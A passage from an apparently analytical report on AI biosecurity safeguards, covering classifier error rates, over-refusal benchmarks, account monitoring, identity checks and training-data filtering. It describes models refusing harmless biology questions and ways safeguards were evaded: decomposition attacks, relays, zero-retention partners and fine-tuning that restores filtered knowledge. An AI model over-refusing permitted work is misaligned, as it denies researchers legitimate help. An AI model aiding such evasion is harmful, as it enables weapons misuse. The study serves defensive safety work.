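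The 99% figure is also imprecise. It corresponds to one or two wrong refusals out of 144, so the true error rate could be 4%. Across 100 million harmless conversations a day, an error rate of 1% would produce a million false flags and a rate of 0.05% would produce 50,000, but a test would have to be far larger to distinguish between those rates.

Missed attempts are even harder to count. A provider can measure sensitivity on attacks that testers wrote, but it has no list of the real attempts that got past it. To find them, it would have to read conversations that no classifier had flagged. In the example, the first classifier misses one real attempt a day among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations. A team that read 10,000 of these at random would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

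Even an investigation may not settle whether a flag was correct. In 2026 Anthropic cut off several researchers whose work looked like possible weapons research. They had evaded its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but Anthropic did not know whether they wanted to make a weapon, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* in Tom's Guide. A provider could count these cases as successes or as false alarms, and nobody outside the research groups could say which was right.

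### Harmless science that gets blocked

In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) put 73 harmless science questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and 21 of them to Meta's Muse Spark. The questions were worded as a beginner might ask them and covered subjects from food science to astronomy. Richter counted the numbers in each answer, such as times, temperatures and volumes, and interpreted an answer with none as "overmoderation". By this measure, ChatGPT overmoderated its answers to more than half of the questions.

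This measure is too crude to show that safeguards were responsible. The questions did not ask for numbers, and a chatbot may leave them out to keep an answer short for a beginner. Richter also worked alone and tested Muse Spark on too few questions for a fair comparison. The firmest result is that Claude wrongly blocked three of 73 questions, or about 4% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 11%). Those three concerned storing protein samples and growing ordinary bacteria. The figure applies to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced.

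Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) designed a better comparison in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target protein and its level of risk. A harmless version might involve a human protein, and a dual-use version a toxin. They ran each of the 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

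Models with high refusal rates were not necessarily good at recognising danger. Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the levels of risk, although six models refused more often. Applied Scientific Intelligence's public results page, *RefusalBench*, lists nine models that refused at least 95% of a separate set of clearly dangerous prompts. These nine refused between 3% and 91% of harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling the levels of risk apart, and no better at detecting dual-use requests. Its extra refusals apparently affected researchers without improving safety.

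These results also call for caution because the prompts cover only protein design, language models judged the answers, and Weidener and colleagues assigned the risk levels from official lists of organisms and toxins. A protein that binds to a toxin might be an antidote, so agreeing to help design one is not clearly a mistake. The team also scored models with Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate and so gives a percentage point of each the same weight. In the example of 100 million conversations, one more point of sensitivity would catch one extra attempt every ten days, while one more point in the false positive rate would add a million false flags a day.

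Companies that build their own screening from free software may do even worse. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of open-source classifiers on 33 harmful tasks and 40 legitimate ones. The classifiers missed harmful tasks, flagged legitimate research, and often gave the wrong reasons for their decisions.

Working biologists report similar problems, although their complaints cannot show how common these are. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a laboratory method removes human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded some of the open-weight answers above Opus 5's.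 The test used a single question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. Still, he and Constantinides conclude that researchers in the affected fields need a backup model for tasks that Claude refuses. If that model runs on a researcher's own computer, the provider gains no safety from the refusal and can no longer monitor what the user does.

The largest known case of wrongful blocking was deliberate. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 declined users' questions about how caterpillars become butterflies and about open problems in cancer research, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology blocked, expecting many false positives, because it wanted to release the model for other uses without waiting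 weeks or months for a more precise classifier. In August it rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology blocks in its own tests. It did not publish the starting number, so outsiders cannot work out how many remain. Fable 5 still does not answer requests in virology, toxicology or molecular design, which Anthropic acknowledges makes it unusable for professional biology research.

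OpenAI, by contrast, appears to have favoured fewer refusals. Executives told staff that its models should not refuse too often, because they did not want to block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The same investigation found that some users who asked about weapons or poisons had received step-by-step guides. It also reported that Claude's restrictions had hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak, as Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* recounts. These accounts are second-hand and give no figures, but they make the executives' concern look reasonable, since a refusal during an outbreak can do more harm than irritating a user.

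### A threshold for each consequence

How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on what it does with a flag. Let p be the precision of the flags, L the harm prevented by acting on a real attempt, and C the harm that the same action does to an innocent person. On average, acting does more good than harm when p × L > (1 − p) × C. This means that L must be more than C multiplied by the number of false flags for each real one. In the example, that number is about 5,600 after the first classifier and about 62 after the second.

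Blocking an answer can meet this condition even at 5,600 to one. Most innocent users lose a single answer and can rephrase the question. Fable 5 users still get an answer, because the software sends blocked requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Keeping a detailed answer from someone who is building a weapon could well be worth 5,600 of these interruptions. The argument is weaker for a virologist whose questions trigger the classifier every day, because interruptions that frequent make the tool unusable.

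Closing an account does more damage. If the provider in the example closed an account after every flag, it would wrongly close about 50,000 a day, or 18 million a year. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists bans at a similar rate, about 63,000 a day, or 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, for violations of all kinds. Users appealed 398,000 of these bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about 11% of the appeals. In the second half of 2024, it reversed 1,500 of 36,000 appeals, or 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

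The reversals amount to only 0.4% of all bans in 2026, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them were probably innocent too. If bans that were not appealed were wrong as often as those that were, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. Neither estimate is specific to CBRN weapons, because Anthropic does not separate those bans from the rest.

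Reporting someone to the police can lead to an investigation or a search, which an apology does not undo. L is the harm of a pandemic multiplied by the chance that this person would have succeeded and by the chance that the report would have stopped them. So the fact that a pandemic might kill millions does not by itself justify almost any number of wrongful reports. The chance that a report stops a real attempt also falls when the police receive more reports than they can investigate. Suppose they can investigate 500 a day. If they receive all 50,000 flags and choose at random, they will reach one real attempt about every eleven days. If they receive only the 508 that remain after the second classifier, they will reach about 8 real attempts a day.

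Raising the threshold of the same classifier would reduce the number of reports but would not make the classifier good at identifying dangerous people. A score close to 1 means that the text almost certainly contains forbidden material, and a vaccine researcher's question can contain it as clearly as an attacker's. Anthropic faced this difficulty with the researchers it cut off in 2026. It had enough evidence to ban them but withheld their names, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

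To justify a report, a provider needs evidence about the user as well as the text, such as what they asked in other weeks or whether they work at the laboratory they name. Suppose one such piece of evidence is 100 times as common among the 8 real flags as among the 500 false ones. About 62% of the flags with this evidence would then be real. That might be enough to close an account after human review, but if the provider also reported each of these users to the police, nearly four in ten reports would concern someone innocent.

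## Monitoring accounts and checking who holds them

A flagged message seldom shows who sent it or what they want. To find out, a provider has to check what else the account holder has asked, over how long, from where and under what name. This can reveal projects that no single message would, but only if the provider can tell which messages came from the same person.

### Why single messages can look harmless

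In a decomposition attack, a user splits a task that a model would refuse into smaller questions that it will answer, then combines the answers elsewhere. Each question is legitimate on its own, and students and engineers may ask the same ones every day, so a more accurate classifier would not help much.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 difficult biology questions that models with strong safety training usually refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's replies, it answered about 51% correctly. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, and picking the right option doesn't show that someone could do the laboratory work.

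They also tested whether a filter that checks one prompt at a time could recognise the split-up questions. They measured this by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Llama Guard 3, a free classifier from Meta, scored 0.60. After training on examples of the same attack, it reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks.

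Real users also split tasks across sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operation building surveillance malware. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent once the user spread the work over smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets also divided its work so that no single session revealed the purpose. In the biological cases Anthropic describes, the users relied more on hiding their identity and location.

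### From a flag to a ban

An account pipeline first stores each flag under the account that caused it, with the date, the topic and the classifier's score. Most flags mean little alone. Because storing a flag does not interrupt the user, the provider can record signals too weak to justify blocking an answer.

When an account's record looks suspicious enough, a language model can read the flagged conversations together and summarise them for a reviewer. Anthropic's tool for nuclear flags did this with a group of alarming messages and found that they were about the news. Summaries save a lot of reading, but a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot notice its errors.

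A human investigator can then compare the conversations with facts the classifier did not have. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, along with every related exchange. Although this ended the immediate problem, Anthropic still investigated, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

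If the investigator finds a problem, the provider can ban the account or restrict it, for example by blocking biology requests or asking for identification. A restriction does less damage if the investigator is wrong. A ban also alerts a guilty user, who may open another account.

The provider has to search for linked accounts, which may share a payment card, a network address or a pattern of use. Anthropic counts a weapons operation as disrupted once it has banned every account it can link to the people behind it. It linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was writing software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine makes sense if the aim is to keep the team out, but a provider that links accounts by a shared network address could also ban someone's colleague or flatmate.

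### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose that one account in 10 million belongs to someone seeking a weapon, and that a certain flag is five times likelier to come from such a person than from anyone else. One flag improves the odds from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 2 million. Under Bayes' rule, each further independent flag multiplies the odds by five again:

odds after n flags = starting odds × 5^n

Ten flags multiply the odds by 5^10 (about 9.8 million), bringing them to roughly even. An eleventh flag would raise the probability to about 83%.

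If there were ten attackers among 100 million accounts and all of them collected ten flags, about ten innocent accounts would also reach ten flags. Investigators would then have about 20 accounts to review, a manageable number and far less work than reviewing 50,000 flagged conversations a day. The drawback of waiting for ten flags is that by then the user has asked ten suspicious questions, and the model may have answered all of them.

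The calculation also requires the flags to be independent, so that an innocent person who triggers one is no more likely to trigger another. This is false for a virologist who asks about the same virus every working day and triggers the same flag each time. If the software multiplied the odds by five every day, it would rate the virologist as likely as not to be seeking a weapon after ten days, and about 9.5 million times more likely than not after 20.

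But the virologist's job causes all 20 flags. Once the first has shown that this person works on a dangerous virus, the later flags add almost nothing, because an attacker and a virologist are about equally likely to ask about the virus again, so the correct multiplier for each later flag is close to one.

Repeated flags don't help a provider tell attackers from researchers who trigger them just as often. Suppose a provider's 100 million accounts include ten attackers and 10,000 researchers, and each of these attackers and researchers triggers the flag daily. After ten days, 10,010 accounts have ten flags each, and about 0.1% of them belong to attackers. The share is the same after a year. The provider needs a sign that is more common among attackers, such as a claim to work at a laboratory that does not exist. If attackers were 100 times as likely as researchers to show this sign, about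 one in 11 of the flagged accounts that showed it would belong to an attacker.

Heavy users collect more false flags, so a fair score would have to adjust for the number of prompts. At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, 20,000 harmless prompts produce about ten false flags. But if the software simply divides flags by prompts, an attacker who also uses the account for a lot of ordinary work will look safer than one who does not.

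### Tests of monitors that remember

Brown and colleagues tried to deal with that last problem by storing only the most suspicious prompts, up to 30 per user. They simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each, and a language model read each user's stored prompts together and labelled the user harmful or harmless. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one, so most of the benefit depended on a model that could reason about the whole list. False positives still rose considerably when harmless prompts made up most of an attacker's traffic.

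A monitor also has to react in time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents and marked a "harm window" in each harmful one. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. A flag before the window may interrupt innocent work, and a flag after it is too late to prevent the harm. In the split-task transcripts, the window was typically ten messages long. Across 17 monitor configurations, the better designs reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks, but all were poor at raising their first flag inside the window.

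These results are also hard to apply to a public chatbot. A language model wrote the agents' side of the transcripts and simulated the tools they used. Pramod and colleagues let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which could mean up to 10 million false flags a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Each transcript contained the whole task, so no monitor had to piece it together from separate conversations.

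*Magnet* (2026) argues that a monitor for separate conversations should track how much of a dangerous capability the user has assembled from the model's answers, instead of trying to infer intent. This helps when a user's aims remain unclear even after an investigation. It does not solve the virologist's problem, though, because a vaccine researcher may assemble much of the same capability.

All of these methods depend on linking conversations that belong together. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no account data. It turns each request into a list of numbers and compares it with earlier requests from all users. One model is trained to give similar numbers to requests that are parts of the same harmful goal. A second model, without this training, helps avoid flagging harmless requests on similar topics. In tests on a dataset of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate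 detected more than 76% of harmful goals with a false positive rate below 0.2%. That is impressive without account data, but at 100 million requests a day, a 0.2% rate would produce 200,000 false flags. The lack of account data also means that TwinGate can't identify which users to ban.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They tested ten defences on 91 tasks that an attacker could divide among identities with no visible connection, and on 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. A defence could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. The limits were generous, since 0.5% is ten times the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest CBRN classifiers on live traffic.

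They also proved that part of the problem is unavoidable. If requests from separate identities look the same whether or not one person is collecting the answers, analysing the requests cannot show which is happening. The provider needs either information from elsewhere, such as a reliable way to link identities, or a way to make new identities harder to obtain. The experiments used tasks that a computer could check, and a biological project might leave more recognisable traces, but the proof does not depend on the subject.

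### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, shows how this works in practice. Its five biological cases involve researchers whom Anthropic banned but did not name.

The chikungunya application led investigators to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The platform disguised the origin of its traffic and used a zero data retention service, which hid the content. It sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments.

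The platform's operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing it through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. Anthropic had completed every step in the pipeline, including the search for linked accounts, but caused only a short interruption.

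Also in May, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. But the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude on a subject Anthropic considers among the most dangerous, and account monitoring should catch that pattern early.

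In the third case, an account that appeared to belong to one user was a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application concerned how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because it was about weakening a virus. Adding up the flags on an account doesn't work for a relay, because the flags come from unrelated customers and the same customer's next request may arrive through a different account.

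The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this through because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned these accounts for evading its regional restrictions, and it could establish the evasion without deciding what the research was for. A provider without such restrictions would have had to decide whether to ban them based on the science alone.

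Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search started from institutions, it provides little information about how many private individuals are looking for help with a weapon.

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in the five cases intended harm, and some may not have known the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If users don't know what their work is for, a provider could judge their intentions correctly and still miss a weapons programme.

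News reports can easily omit this caveat. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* repeated it, but Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the cases as people using the models to develop biological weapons. If Anthropic had named the scientists, some readers would have concluded that they were making weapons, even though Anthropic considered the evidence inconclusive.

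Outsiders cannot check any of this because the details they would need are secret. The company also has an interest in appearing vigilant, and was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. But it also reported that a banned operator had returned and that Claude had kept helping, which a company interested only in its image would probably have left out.

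### Verified customers and trusted access

Anthropic concludes that it can offer its most advanced biological capabilities safely only through trusted access programmes. These programmes loosen the safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, while the model continues to refuse requests from everyone else.

Identity checks on AI users are usually compared with those at banks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that American "know your customer" rules require banks to form a reasonable belief that they know who each customer is, and suggests that developers could do the same for dual-use models. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving AI tools to cyber defenders, sets out the steps. An organisation applies and names the staff who would have access. The developer checks the organisation's legal status and security, and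 perhaps the backgrounds of those staff. Users then prove who they are each time they log in, for example with a hardware key, and may have to work at a secure terminal to use the riskiest models.

OpenAI runs a programme of this kind for biology. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant must show a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and the authority to apply on its behalf. The planned research has to fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. The terms also cover what happens inside the organisation:

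- It needs channels for reporting misconduct and controls against misuse by its own staff, such as regular reviews of who has access.
- A named person must oversee the use of the programme.
- It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.
- OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must cover the cost of claims that arise from use in breach of the terms.

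OpenAI has a separate, more capable model for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind. During its research preview, staff reviewed each application, and only institutions doing legitimate research could qualify, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) states that eligible organisations worldwide can apply since 11 September 2026. Both programmes admit organisations, not individuals, so a university virologist can probably get access, but a retired virologist or an amateur working alone probably cannot, even for harmless work.

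*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) estimates that checking identities would have a one-time cost of under $2 per user, using existing services such as Stripe Identity or ORCID, a registry of researchers. Its proposed system detects when an answer draws on virology and checks whether the user has permission before the model continues. At $2 each, checking 100 million users would cost $200 million, while checking the 10,000 researchers in the earlier example would cost $20,000. The estimate excludes the cost of staff who assess whether a research purpose makes sense and of the oversight that OpenAI requires of its customers. Those costs are probably much larger, and they burden small laboratories most.

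Verification can also make monitoring of unverified accounts more accurate. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 researchers who trigger a flag every day get verified, and that one of the ten attackers does too. That leaves 1,009 unverified accounts that trigger the flag, nine of which belong to attackers. About one in 112 of these accounts belongs to an attacker, compared with one in 1,001 before verification. But the attacker who passed the check now has a model with looser safeguards.

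A check at sign-up also does not show who uses the account afterwards. Marshall and colleagues list shared credentials, false identities and the difficulty of verifying someone's intentions among the main obstacles to giving researchers special access. A customer can pass the check and then sell access. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, the attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks. OpenAI's terms address this partly by making the customer responsible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests penalising users who let others into their accounts.

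Insiders can misuse access as well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at companies that label its data had obtained an API key through a flaw. They could use several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was running without classifiers that block biological content. They had access for several weeks, and to Mythos Preview for about two. Anthropic closed the gap within a day of learning about it, but the alert came from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had apparently missed the activity.

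Verification probably would not have resolved Anthropic's five biological cases either. The users were real scientists, and several worked for institutions that could have confirmed this. A provider that checked them would have learned their names and employers, but would still have had to decide whether to trust a military institute or a state research programme. That decision is closer to a foreign policy judgement than to an identity check. Verification is more useful against impostors who claim to work at a laboratory, and against banned users who need a new identity each time they return.

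### When the provider cannot see the user

Account monitoring also depends on how long the provider keeps its records. OpenAI usually keeps them for 30 days, while Google's cloud service keeps them for 90 days under its standard tier and 60 days under another tier for certain Claude models, including Fable and Mythos, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

These differences matter for slow projects. Suppose an attacker triggers one independent flag a week, with the same factor of five and starting odds of 1 in 10 million that the user is an attacker. Thirty days of records contain about four flags, which raise the odds to only 1 in 16,000. Sixty days contain about eight, which raise them to 1 in 26, and ninety days contain about 12, which raise them to 24 to one. A provider could keep counting for years if it deleted the text but kept the date, category and score of each flag. However, a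 human investigator would then have no text to read, and so could not recognise a legitimate user such as a virologist.

Under zero data retention, a provider has no earlier conversations to compare, and the chikungunya platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Most customers who want it have ordinary reasons, such as protecting patient records or trade secrets. Anthropic's compromise, in which the customer stores the logs, would suit these customers but would work poorly against a reseller, because the reseller's own staff would receive the warnings.

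Products built on another company's model also hide individual users from the model's provider. A research tool, for example, may send thousands of customers' questions through a single account. If it sends 100,000 harmless conversations a day and the false positive rate is 0.05%, the account collects about 50 false flags daily. Software that added these up as if they came from one person would soon rate the tool as a certain attacker. The provider can raise the threshold for such accounts, but it would then miss a dangerous customer among the others. It can also cut off the whole product, including all its harmless users.

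A per-user identifier solves part of this problem. The product's maker attaches a code to each request that stays the same for each customer but does not reveal a name. The provider can then add up one person's flags, compare their questions across weeks, and block one code without shutting down the product. If an investigation finds something serious, the product's maker can use the code to identify the customer. In the terms used by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, the codes turn anonymous traffic into the persistent, recognisable groups that a monitor needs.

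The codes are only as reliable as the company that assigns them. A reseller that wants to protect its customers can give each of them a new code every day, or give all of them the same one. Even an honest company may let anyone get a new code by opening another account with a new email address. Someone who uses two products will have a different code in each, even if both run on the same model. Linking the codes would require the makers of both products to check identities and share the results, so people could no longer use these products anonymously.

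## Screening the data that models are trained on

Screening hazardous text out of training data reduces the amount of dangerous information a model can provide, no matter who runs it. Unlike account monitoring, it does not depend on knowing who the users are.

### How to filter 400 million documents

A training dataset is too large for people to read, and having a large language model read all of it would cost too much. Developers therefore filter in stages, passing only suspicious documents to a slower check, as chatbot classifiers do with exchanges. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a filter designed to remove biology close to weapons work from a dataset whose main part held about 410 million documents.

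They first had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on these subjects, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. Software then searched every document for them. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks and stayed in the dataset. A small classifier scored the rest, and the software removed those above a threshold. To keep the amount of science in the training text roughly constant, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword search had flagged but that scored below the threshold.

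Keywords alone are a crude filter; the list included "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", for example. In a test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were relevant. Its precision was probably much lower on ordinary web pages. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.5, it flagged only about one in nine of the documents the keywords caught.

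False positives in data screening do less harm than those from a chatbot's filter, because no user is refused an answer. But they occur mostly in immunology, vaccine research and similar fields, so the model may be weaker in those fields.

The most compute-intensive version of the filter added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. About two thirds of that was used to prepare examples and labels for the classifier, which a developer could reuse for its next model. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset among the difficulties of filtering. Going by these figures, errors are a bigger problem than cost.

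### How much the models forgot

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the model saw each choice separately, and the one it rated most probable counted as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

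Training had a long main phase and a short final phase with more scientific text, and the team could filter each differently.

| Filter | Documents removed (main phase, final phase) | Multiple choice | Choices shown separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final phase | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

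Filtering removed 40% to 50% of the model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice test, and nearly all of it on the harder test. The higher general score in the last row comes mostly from a reading comprehension test unrelated to biology, so it is probably due to chance variation between training runs. The same variation could hide a small loss of general ability.

The team also trained models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain errors. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

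Anthropic tried filtering training data for information about all CBRN weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six kinds of classifier on test documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules performed best but was too expensive to run on a whole dataset, so they used a much smaller classifier that did almost as well.

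Chen and colleagues also had Sonnet double-check what the small classifier flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter. They suspect that the invented test documents were too unlike real web pages. A regulator that approved filters by their accuracy on such a test could therefore approve one that doesn't reduce a model's hazardous knowledge.

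Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin above random guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. General abilities did not drop significantly, but stricter thresholds began to reduce performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, the share of data removed or the extra computation required, so outsiders cannot properly compare this filter with the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

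Removing a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. With this filtering, the largest model knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, leaving a model that knew about as much as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology.

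Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging. However, medicine is easier to target than weapons-related virology, because medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, while the latter is a small part of a field that developers otherwise want to keep.

The filtering method also affected refusals. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline medical questions, the models trained on data with whole documents removed declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models didn't have this problem, and they declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model.

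### How long the effect survives retraining

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further (fine-tuning) and may be able to teach it what the developer left out. Researchers measure a filtered model's resistance to this by fine-tuning it on the missing subject and counting how much text it needs to match an unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose knowledge the team had tried to suppress after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to undo the suppression but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

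The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, which O'Brien and colleagues say is not a large amount of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats it as enough to recover the lost performance and estimates that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. But every developer that filters its data also creates a collection of the text an attacker would want, and has to keep it secure or delete it. The *Deep Ignorance* team did not release its collection.

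In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data but, at regular intervals, used some of the removed medical text to make it worse at predicting such documents. At one billion parameters, the model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. The advantage was 20-fold at this size but only threefold in their smallest model. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the model trained on, so the obstacle is still small.

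### What a filtered model can still do

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous text supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Combining filtering with suppression of the knowledge after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

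They argue that if a model can find a paper by searching, its user could have found it too, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a novice who finds a virology paper may still need the model to explain it. A provider that runs the model on its own servers could also use this ability to search, by giving verified researchers a database of the removed papers and withholding it from everyone else.

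A capable model may also work out what the developer removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from phrases scattered through those documents. A model that can reason through a research problem might reconstruct much more. These experiments can't settle whether it would, because the largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Filtering had a larger effect in larger models, but those results measure what a model absorbed from its training text, and a stronger model may depend less on that.

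Filtering training data too broadly is also hard to undo. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier within weeks of complaints, but a developer would have to train a model further to teach it virology that had been filtered out. A developer that wanted to serve both the public and verified virologists might need two models.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to produce models with and without dual-use knowledge from one training run. The model has a separate group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. When it trains on virology, only the virology group changes, so the developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one run can produce 16 versions. In models of up to five billion parameters, deleting a group removed knowledge about as well as filtering the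 training data did, and was about as hard to reverse by fine-tuning. Anthropic has not used the method in Claude, and it acknowledges that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Models trained on proteins and genomes

Specialised biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. They can predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards. Filtering is also simpler for sequences than for text, because databases already record which organism a sequence comes from. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data for this model of whole genomes.

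Users can partly reverse the effects of data filtering by fine-tuning the model. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the missing ability the fine-tuning restored.

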